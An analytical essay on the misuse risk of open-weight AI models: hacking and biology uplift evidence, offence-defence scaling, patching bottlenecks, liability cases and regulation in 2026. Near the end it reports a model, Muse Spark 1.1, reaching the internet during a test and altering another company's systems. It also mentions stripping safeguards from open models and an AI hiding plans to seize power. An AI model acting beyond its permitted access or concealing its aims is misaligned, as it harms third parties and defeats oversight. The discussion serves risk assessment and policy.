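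Lambert's best point is that finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser with about $1,000 of computing. Lambert notes that a criminal would still have to bring victims to a malicious website and profit from the stolen files. As in Sandberg and Nelson's model, help with one step matters less if another is harder, and which step is hardest depends on the attacker. Organised criminals can already do the other steps, so a cheap source of new flaws may be almost all they lack.

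The evidence no longer supports the low estimate made for hacking in 2024. The abilities are much greater, the lag is shorter, and GLM-5.3 gives everyone abilities that only vetted defenders had in April. But nobody has yet shown an increase in successful attacks and traced it to open models.

### What a laboratory trial found

With biological weapons, by contrast, the possible damage is enormous and there is hardly any record to learn from. The known cases of worrying use, such as the five that Anthropic described, involve research that could support weapons rather than actual attacks. Estimates of the marginal risk therefore have to rely on experiments.

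The early experiments tested whether AI gives people information they couldn't find online. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main barrier, as the Livermore experiment also suggested for nuclear weapons.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps with practical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together represented the practical work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with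 five in the internet group (6.6%), out of about 76 in each.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.6 (a large help).

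This trial is the best evidence available on the question, and it counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into virologists. But so few people finished that it could detect little except a very large effect. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the 95% range for the ratio between their success rates is about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is consistent with a near-tripling. Small improvements may also compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, the chance of passing all five would rise by a factor of about 5.4. The trial gives no sign of such compounding, and the steps of real laboratory work aren't independent, but nine completions are too few to rule it out.

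The trial's results also may not apply to newer models or to other people. If CAISI is right that GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after the trial ended, then by June 2026 a freely downloadable model had overtaken every model the participants used. CAISI's comparison covers mathematics, software and general science, and it may not hold for laboratory coaching. The participants were beginners who had a few weeks, whereas a determined attacker could spend years. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, whom Righetti thinks are more likely to attempt an attack.

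Hong and colleagues compared AI with no AI, not open models with closed ones, so their result is useful here mainly as an upper limit on how much open models help. If the leading models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help, the weaker open models of the time probably gave them no more. That limit rises with each generation of models, and nobody has published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

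### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

A developer can also estimate the risk of a particular release beforehand. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in biology and hacking. Even after the researchers had trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology.

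The test covers the fourth step of the framework more thoroughly than any of the seven earlier studies, except perhaps the one on child abuse imagery. It compares the model with both closed and open ones, and it assumes a capable attacker. But the company was testing its own product and, like any test done at release, this one could not cover later modifications.

Safeguards in later open models are uneven. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions, the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct. If a hosted model refuses someone seeking to cause harm, that person could therefore get a fuller answer from an open model, though it might be wrong.

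### The moving baseline

The finding that gpt-oss added slightly to what other open models could do exposes the main weakness of marginal analysis. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that ten companies publish ten models in turn, and that each raises the total risk by 10% of whatever level the last one left. Every company can truthfully say that its own release makes only a minor difference. After ten releases the risk is

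1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times its original level. The tenth release alone adds about 24% of the original risk, more than twice what the first one added, yet its publisher reports the same 10%.

Kapoor and colleagues say that an assessor can compare a release with the present situation or with a hypothetical baseline, such as the same model available only through a programming interface. Their framework doesn't require developers to choose the baseline that would be most informative about the total, and the present situation is both the easiest to measure and the one that makes a release look least risky. Özcan and colleagues objected to the standard OpenAI used for this reason.

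An assessor could instead fix the baseline at a date and ask how much all the releases since then have added in total. To keep the total rise over ten releases to 50%, each could add only about 4.1%, because 1.041¹⁰ is roughly 1.5. This would require someone to track the total, which no single developer has a reason to do.

The figure of 2.6 is an illustration, and the real total could be lower because defences improve between releases, which lowers the baseline again. A new model may also add almost nothing if it only matches the best one already available, as most new open models do. The moving baseline is most dangerous when each release is a little better than the last, as with the leading open models of 2025 and 2026. GLM-5.3 was a larger improvement, at least on the tasks where GLM-5.2 had always failed.

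### If others release anyway

A serious reply to the moving baseline is that no developer controls the other nine releases. If one of the ten holds back and the rest publish, the total risk falls from about 2.6 times the original level to about 2.4, a cut of 9%. The company loses the whole benefit of publishing and its users lose the model, all for a small reduction in a risk that other people mostly create. The companies are in the same position as the fishing crews in Morrow's example.

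Events in June 2026 illustrated the reply. On 16 June, four days after the government order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai published GLM-5.2. A few days later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described it as able to match Claude Opus 4.8 on long tasks and popular in Silicon Valley. Lambert's *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) recalled that the industry was still reeling from the restriction. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

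The timing was presumably a coincidence, since a company can't train such a model in four days. GLM-5.2 was coming whatever the American government did, which makes it a better illustration. But CAISI's tests show that it was not an equal substitute in June. The earlier Mythos Preview, a rough stand-in for the restricted models, scored 57% on ExploitBench against GLM-5.2's 21%. If every would-be attacker switched to GLM-5.2, and if harm were proportional to the score, then r in the substitution formula would be 1 and q would be about 0.37, so keeping Mythos Preview from them would still prevent about 63% of the harm.

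By the end of August, the same calculation puts the share prevented at only about 11%. Anthropic's own figures show 50 complete attacks for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview, which makes q about 0.89. The percentages are only rough, because the two tests count different things and neither measures harm, but the drop is clear. Withholding Mythos Preview achieved a good deal for a little under five months, from its announcement in April until the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, and not much afterwards.

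Uren's conclusion was therefore premature in June and close to right by September, but only for models at the level of Mythos Preview. Developers of closed models had more capable ones by then. Although the tests differ, Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that withholding the newest models still denies attackers capabilities that no open model provides. One developer's restraint therefore delays attackers' access by a few months, which may or may not give defenders enough time.

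The reply also depends on rivals progressing at the same speed whatever a company does, which may not be true. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' answers. Axios reported the claim without confirmation, and Z.ai did not respond. If it is true, part of the ability that made American restrictions look pointless came from American models, and limiting who can query a company's best model also slows the open models that follow. Publishing weights helps rivals more directly, since any company could have started from GLM-5.2, as Z.ai did. A release therefore adds its own harm and brings the next release closer, but a comparison made on the day of publication leaves out the second effect.

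## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Both criminals and the staff who protect hospitals, banks and software projects download open models. If these defenders gain more than attackers do, a release can reduce harm even though it gives criminals a better tool. In the harm formula, this happens when s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, falls by a larger factor than the number of attempts rises.

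### The case for equal tools

Microsoft and the 24 other organisations that first signed the July letter on open weights rest much of their case on the possibility that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter had 77 signatories within days, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, and over a hundred by August. The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that many teams looking for flaws, in the models and in other software, will find and repair more of them than a few companies could.

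Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, goes further in the company's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), about "superintelligence", AI that is more capable than people. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to make all systems more secure than they are today. He compares this to a lawsuit in which both sides have superintelligent lawyers. He also expects the police and the armed forces to have more computing power than criminals, and so to get more out of the same models.

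The comparison with lawyers is incomplete because opposing lawyers argue a single case, while a hacker can try thousands of organisations and needs only one that hasn't fixed its software. Much therefore depends on whether the least careful defenders use the new tools, and giving them access doesn't ensure that they will.

Three days after the letter appeared, Amodei replied for Anthropic, agreeing that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and wanted tests before release to settle the matter. The signatories were more cautious than he implied, since they wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Tests before release can't fully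 settle the question, because they measure what a model can do but not how quickly defenders, such as a town hall, will install updates.

In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares Zuckerberg's reasoning to the American slogan that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. He writes that Cold War strategists struggled to keep two nuclear powers in a stable balance, whereas Zuckerberg's plan would involve 8.3 billion people. Wroe also fears a very damaging period before any balance is reached. He rejects the analogy with open-source software because security experts worry mainly about deliberate misuse of open models, not accidental mistakes in them. Volunteers can correct a mistake, but a criminal has no reason to use the corrected version.

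The comparison with guns is unfair in one respect, because a defender whose model finds a flaw can fix it before anyone attacks, while owning a gun doesn't make a person immune to bullets. Wroe's worry about the period before attackers and defenders reach a balance is harder to answer.

Companies on both sides would profit if their argument prevailed. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft rents out computing power, Hugging Face distributes open models, and Meta says it will soon resume publishing some of its own. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, points out that Zuckerberg's proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. Legal protection for distillation, for example, would let Meta train its models on the output of rivals' models. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, has accused the leading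 closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei replies that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal. OpenAI signed the letter although it sells access to closed models, so a company's position doesn't always follow from its main business.

### How attack and defence scale

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, changes when attackers and defenders both become more capable. In its model of hacking, an attacker benefits from finding a flaw only if the defenders haven't found it too.

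Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each find a share x of them, independently of one another. Attackers find 100x flaws. For each of these, the chance that defenders missed it is 1 − x. So:

flaws known only to attackers = 100 × x × (1 − x)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently with equal skill. If each side finds a tenth of the flaws, attackers have on average 9 that defenders don't know about. If each finds half, attackers have 25, and if each finds nine-tenths, they have 9 again. Better tools therefore help attackers at first, because two sides that find few flaws seldom find the same ones. As the tools improve further, they help defenders, who eventually find nearly all the flaws.

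Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in their model of ground invasions. They mention the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap. Because an attacker can concentrate on any gap, walling a whole border is much more than twice as useful as walling half of it.

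In this example, the public is no safer at 90% than it was at 10%, and it has had to live through the more dangerous period in between. Nobody knows what x is today, because nobody can count the remaining flaws, but Firefox offers a hint. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier model. Since so many flaws remained in an old program that many people had already examined, defenders had probably found a fairly small share of its flaws until then.

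Attackers and defenders who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, and this overlap favours wide access. If c measures the overlap, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete), the number of flaws in the example known only to attackers becomes 100 × x × (1 − x) × (1 − c). At x = 0.5 and c = 0.6 it is 10 instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe also concluded that more overlap would favour defenders, and thought that automated tools might produce it.

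Second, one side may be more capable than the other. If attackers find a share a of the flaws and defenders a share d, attackers alone know of about 100 × a × (1 − d) flaws. In these terms, Zuckerberg's point about computing power is that d will be larger than a. If attackers find half of the flaws and defenders find 80%, attackers have only about 10 left for a surprise attack.

Unequal shares also explain why sensible people disagree about releases. In a made-up example, a release would let attackers and defenders each find half of the flaws, leaving attackers with 25 flaws.

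- If attackers could already find 40%, perhaps by deceiving a hosted model, and defenders only 10%, attackers had 36 flaws to themselves before the release. The release helps the defenders.
- If attackers could find only 10% and approved defenders already found 50%, attackers had 5. The release makes matters five times worse.

The signatories of the July letter have the first case in mind. The second resembles Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners and kept it from everyone else. Both cases can occur together, because a large software company may be an approved defender while a regional hospital is not. Anthropic's approach also works only while the capability lag lasts.

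### Slow repairs

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders have repaired every flaw they find. In practice somebody has to write a patch, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. Let f be the share of found flaws that defenders have actually repaired. Attackers can then use:

100 × x × (1 − f × x)

| Share of found flaws that defenders repair (f) | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
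|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 80% | 9 | 30 | 25 |
| 50% | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| 25% | 10 | 44 | 70 |

The table gives the number of flaws that attackers can use, rounded to whole numbers. When defenders repair every flaw they find, better tools eventually help them. When they repair half or less, the number never falls, however good the tools become. In this example, repair below a certain rate therefore prevents the benefit of better tools instead of just delaying it.

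Defenders were slow to repair flaws even before the recent surge in flaws found with AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* summarises the telecommunications company Verizon's 2026 annual report on security breaches, whose data predate the surge. The organisations in the data had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year before. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

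Project Glasswing has made the bottleneck in patching easier to see. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain open-source programs, and they had patched 75 (14%). Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, reports that 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities had been patched. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

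Anthropic thinks the 14% is too low because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, and because some patch flaws without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds it odd that almost nobody has patched these flaws, and objects that outsiders can't check the data because Anthropic won't release the details. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Even so, Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate how few of its reports led to a repair, since a higher number would have been better publicity.

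Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw also own the program. Anthropic says that business customers using a less capable model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Large technology companies can fix their own code too, but most organisations run software that other people wrote, and many neglect it.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls these neglectful organisations "trailing-edge". It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Murphy and Stone think many such businesses have escaped attack because skilled criminals are scarce and concentrate on richer targets. AI could expose these businesses to attack even if their security stays the same.

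Suppose that an attack on a small firm has a 1% chance of earning a criminal $100,000 and costs $3,000 in skilled labour. The expected gain is $1,000, so the criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $300, the attack becomes worthwhile, even though the firm's defences are exactly as weak as before. (These figures are invented.)

It may therefore be wrong to look for a single answer to who gains from wide access. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term "offence-defence balance" can refer to how often people attack, how much damage they do or how difficult an attack is, among other things. The same release could easily make a bank safer and a small clinic less safe.

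Zuckerberg expects defenders to have a decisive advantage in the long run, once AI makes most of the world's code "verifiably secure". Such code would come with a mathematical proof that it lacks certain kinds of flaw. This is a reasonable hope for new programs at well-run companies. Replacing the old software that trailing-edge organisations depend on will take much longer, because somebody has to pay for it. The 100-flaw example also leaves out the new flaws that new programs bring.

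### Why biology is different

Software is close to the best case for the defender. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing a software flaw often improves security. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Also, an attacker could well have found the flaw without help.

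In the 2019 dispute over whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2, an early language model, many people who favoured publication borrowed their arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe later warned that these arguments might not apply to AI, because AI often does harm by imitating people, and society can't patch its habits the way a company patches software. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone to steal money from a company. People recognise one another by voice, and giving everyone a voice generator wouldn't help the person answering the call. Nor does access to an image model help a woman whose classmate has used it to make fake sexual pictures of her.

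A virus is harder still to defend against. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the best case on record, regulators approved the first vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating much of the world took years more. Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up those vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even when it goes well. By contrast, he worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows about sevenfold in two weeks, the average time it took in Project Glasswing to patch a serious flaw, and would grow about a millionfold in 100 days if nothing slowed it.

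Some viruses also resist vaccination altogether. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which still has no vaccine. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, defenders can expect to win in the end if they can cover every point of attack and if covering a point makes it safe. Software roughly meets both conditions, because a given program has a finite number of flaws. Defenders can't count on the same outcome against viruses, because nobody can vaccinate people in advance against every virus that someone might design. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work.

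More computing power may not be enough for defenders to keep up with attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The evidence is thin, and the report treats the overall balance between attackers and defenders as an open question.

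This is why several supporters of open models treat biology separately. The signatories of the July letter use only hacking to argue that defenders need equal tools, and don't mention biology. OpenAI, which also signed, had tested its own open-weight model for biological risk before publishing it. Zuckerberg recommends "additional humility" about biological and chemical weapons because there are few historical precedents. He wants laboratories to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster.

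Wroe argues from this exception that if the strategy can't cope with the most dangerous use, it can't be very reliable for hacking either. That doesn't follow, because the difference between a patch and a vaccine is a good reason to treat hacking and biology differently. But the exception does undermine Zuckerberg's broader claim that balance of power is the foundation of safety, since in biology he relies instead on controlling access to materials, much as the consultants of 1946 did with uranium.

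### Concentrated power as a danger

Supporters of open weights also have an argument that doesn't depend on patches or vaccines. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nobody else could check what they did. The letter's signatories worry that a few closed models could become single points of failure. Thieves could break into one, or it could fail in a way that outsiders can't detect. A month earlier, customers of Fable 5, a hosted model, had suddenly lost access to it.

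This worry fits the harm formula. Few people control a powerful closed model, so N is very small, but they could do enormous damage, as in Bostrom's case of a few governments with strong reasons to do something devastating. A full account of the harm from restricting access has to include what these people might do with the model. Amodei shares part of this concern. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for repression or permanent military superiority.

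Publishing weights is only a partial remedy. Amodei points out that a government could train its most dangerous model in secret, whatever others publish. Companies usually publish models that trail the best ones, so whoever holds the best model stays ahead. Zuckerberg argues that the police can beat criminals because more computing power lets them get more out of the same model, but a government or a large company could beat its critics for the same reason. He accepts that a balance requires more than publication, and says that companies must build enough computing power to let individuals direct most of it. That would depend on the goodwill of the companies that own the machines.

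Open weights limit a company's power over its customers, who can keep using their copies whatever the company decides. Wroe objects that the alternative to open release is regulation by elected governments, not rule by a few companies. This is a fair reply in countries where such regulation exists and works.

### Waiting for a first serious incident

Some people accept that open models may do serious harm but would still wait for it to happen before restricting them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and calls himself neutral about open weights, argued for this in August 2026. He says the public dislikes preparing for disasters but reacts to them readily, often too strongly. He thinks campaigning for restrictions beforehand uses up a great deal of political influence and would probably fail, because the companies that favour open weights are powerful and sincere. He would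 therefore campaign early only against dangers whose first warning would come too late.

In his view, an AI that tried to seize power would be such a danger because it would hide its plans until it was ready. Hacking would not be, because criminals would do some billions of dollars of damage and the government would ban open-weight models long before the internet collapsed. Or defenders might cope, and society would have kept the benefits of open models.

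He finds bioterrorism scarier but reasons in a similar way. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He expects AI to make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax attack that would have killed one person will then kill two, and the government will panic.

Alexander's argument depends on a small incident happening before a large one. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improving so fast, that AI may go from enabling small attacks to enabling large ones before anyone makes an attempt. If attempts come at random, averaging one every three years, and that progress takes one year, the chance of no attempt in that year is about 72%. He replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent. Even if it tripled the rate, the chance of no attempt would still be about 37%.

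A more serious difficulty is that attacks with a contagious virus may not become more effective gradually. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so a slightly better attacker kills slightly more people. A virus that spreads poorly dies out, while one that spreads a little better can cause a pandemic. The first successful attack could therefore be catastrophic. Newton makes the same objection to Zuckerberg, who would adjust his approach to biology if harmful examples began to emerge. Newton writes that Zuckerberg never explains how this approach would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of".

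People also have to recognise the warning. An anthrax letter is plainly an attack, but the harm from hacking may be spread across thousands of ordinary break-ins, each with a different culprit and a careless victim. Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used an AI model, or which one. The damage could grow for a long time without any single event that persuades a government to act.

Once a government acts, it can stop new models from being released but can't recall the old ones. This is a serious problem for hacking, but it shrinks over time as defenders fix the flaws an old model can find. Any help a model could give with a virus would not become less useful in the same way, because a person without immunity is as easy to infect ten years later.

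## Rules that act on users, on releases and on chips

To reduce the harm people do with AI models, a government can regulate users, the companies that publish models, or the businesses that supply computing power. The argument that harm depends on what users choose to do leads to laws against misuse. The argument that it depends on access leads to rules on releases and computing power, because these affect how many people can do harm at all. Some of these rules lose most of their effect as soon as a developer publishes a model's weights.

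| Who has to obey | What the rule can do before publication | What it can still reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Punish misuse of a hosted model | Misuse of any model, if the police can find the culprit |
| Developers | Require tests or forbid the release | Their later models and their own download pages |
| Websites that share models and companies that run them | Little, since they don't have the model yet | Public downloads and rented access, but not private copies |
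| Chip makers and data centres | Slow the training of the model | Training of later models and large-scale use of this one |

### Laws against misuse

Criminal law works as well after a model is published as before. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime whatever model the intruder used. Lawmakers can also extend it to new kinds of misuse. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

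The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues for relying on such laws, with the slogan "Regulate conduct, not code". It compares the alarm over Chinese models to American campaigns against strong encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021, neither of which led to an outright ban.

Punishment works by raising the cost of misuse, which is c in Morrow's inequality. The invented criminal who spends $300 on an AI-assisted attack on a small firm, with an expected return of $1,000, has an expected gain of $700. If he dreads prison as much as losing $200,000, a 0.35% chance of conviction for each attack (about one in 285) would cancel that gain. But a criminal whose country won't extradite him has almost no chance of conviction. Punishment also hardly deters someone who expects to die in the attack, and it comes too late if the crime starts a pandemic.

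### When a distributor is liable for its customers

Victims often can't find the culprit, or find that he has no money, so they sue the company that supplied the tool. American courts have mostly protected suppliers whose products have lawful uses, and the leading cases are about copyright.

In Sony v. Universal (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because some customers used it to copy programmes illegally. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, borrowing a principle from patent law that a company may sell an ordinary article with substantial lawful uses even though some buyers will use it to infringe a patent. Many people used the Betamax to record a programme and watch it later, which the Court considered lawful. The Court also noted that Sony's only contact with these customers was at the moment of sale.

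MGM v. Grokster (2005) concerned file-sharing software that had lawful uses but that people mainly used to copy music and films. The US Supreme Court decided that a jury could hold the distributors liable because of their own intent. They had advertised to former users of Napster, a service known for illegal copying, and they earned more when people used the software heavily. They had also made no effort to filter out infringing files, though that alone would not have been enough to hold them liable.

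The Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) strictly limited this kind of liability. Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had received 163,148 notices of illegal copying in roughly two years. It cut off 32 subscribers for copying and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, though it said that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the copying it knew about. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court threw out the verdict in March, ruling that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. Copyright owners can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

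The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make copyright suits against AI companies over their users' infringement harder to win. A general model such as GLM-5.3 has substantial lawful uses, so a developer that publishes one without promoting infringement is probably safe. Someone who advertises a modified model for an illegal purpose has a weaker defense. If courts extended *Grokster*'s reasoning beyond copyright, the sexual descriptions that accompany many image models built to imitate particular women could count as evidence of intent.

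Aiding and abetting is the nearest doctrine for harms outside copyright, such as a break-in at a hospital, and it also requires intent to help the wrongdoer. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) the Supreme Court refused to hold social-media companies liable for an attack by ISIS, whose propaganda they had hosted. In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025) it rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers. The Court had little doubt that the makers knew of some illegal sales, but Mexico had not identified any specific ones that they helped with.

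Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She argued that intent can sometimes be inferred from knowledge, as when someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person. A developer that publishes weights rarely knows anything that specific. It receives no notices about individual users and has no accounts to close, so it is closer to the maker of the Betamax than to Cox. Doctrines that depend on knowledge and intent therefore strongly protect the developers with the least control over misuse.

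The Sony test also ignores D, the damage from each misuse. A product easily passes if 99.9% of its customers use it lawfully. That makes sense for video recorders, because the other 0.1% cost a film studio a few sales, but less sense for a model that could help a few people start an epidemic.

Victims who sue for negligence have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, not that it intended the harm. A developer that published a model skilled at hacking without testing it might find such a claim hard to defend against. Still, courts are often reluctant to hold a supplier liable for a stranger's deliberate crime. California's SB 1047, the bill that Ng opposed, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

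### European rules on open models

The EU's AI Act allows developers to publish weights and exempts many open models from some of its paperwork. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open licence and publishes its weights and architecture doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other providers owe to regulators and to companies that build on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

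The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models, open or closed, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

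Some of these duties have little effect once a model is published. A developer can evaluate an open model before release, but it won't see most incidents on other people's computers, and protecting a file from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download it. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but the provider can't retrieve copies that people have saved.

The Act also has limited reach over people who modify models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

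### American policy since 2024

In its 2024 report, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being, because the evidence didn't justify restrictions. It recommended that officials collect evidence on the risks, compare it with thresholds and be ready to impose restrictions if a model crossed one. CAISI's tests of Chinese models now supply some of that evidence, but NTIA left the thresholds for others to set.

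Export law has generally left published material alone. In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first American export control on model weights, but according to the forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox*, it covered only certain closed models and excluded any with public weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this control. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new regulation formally removed the control in November 2026.

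Meanwhile the government had used export law against hosted models. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a government letter of 12 June 2026, which cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. As National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out, the government never published the order in its official gazette, so other companies had no rule to follow.

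Ten days earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to cooperate with the government before releasing advanced models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that little is known about the scheme but that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, American oversight in 2026 has mainly covered models whose developers can still monitor and block their users, partly because the closed models were more capable.

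Any American law that required a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers the source code of encryption programs. Weights are a harder case, because nobody writes them and people can't read them the way they read code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

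### Testing before release

In July, Amodei, writing for Anthropic, proposed mandatory tests that would check open and closed models for hacking ability, biological risk and the danger that they will not do what people intend. Start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. American law had no such requirement by late 2026.

MacCarthy supports testing open models too, and uses Meta as an example. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because an outside tester made a mistake, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less strictly.

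Opponents of such tests say they are pointless because anyone can strip out an open model's safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that users can remove the safeguards of closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak because a company that hosts its model can detect and stop much of that. A better answer is to test the model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The test then measures roughly the capabilities a misuser would have, and a developer can't pass just by training the model to refuse.

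A test before release matters only if a failing model stays unpublished. MacCarthy therefore wants the law to forbid dangerous models that fail. This would restrict open weights to some extent, though he calls a general ban "a terrible idea". Amodei says testing has to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

### China's position

China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must encourage open source and openness, and asked them to "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government could have stopped the release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so its officials presumably found the risks of those releases acceptable.

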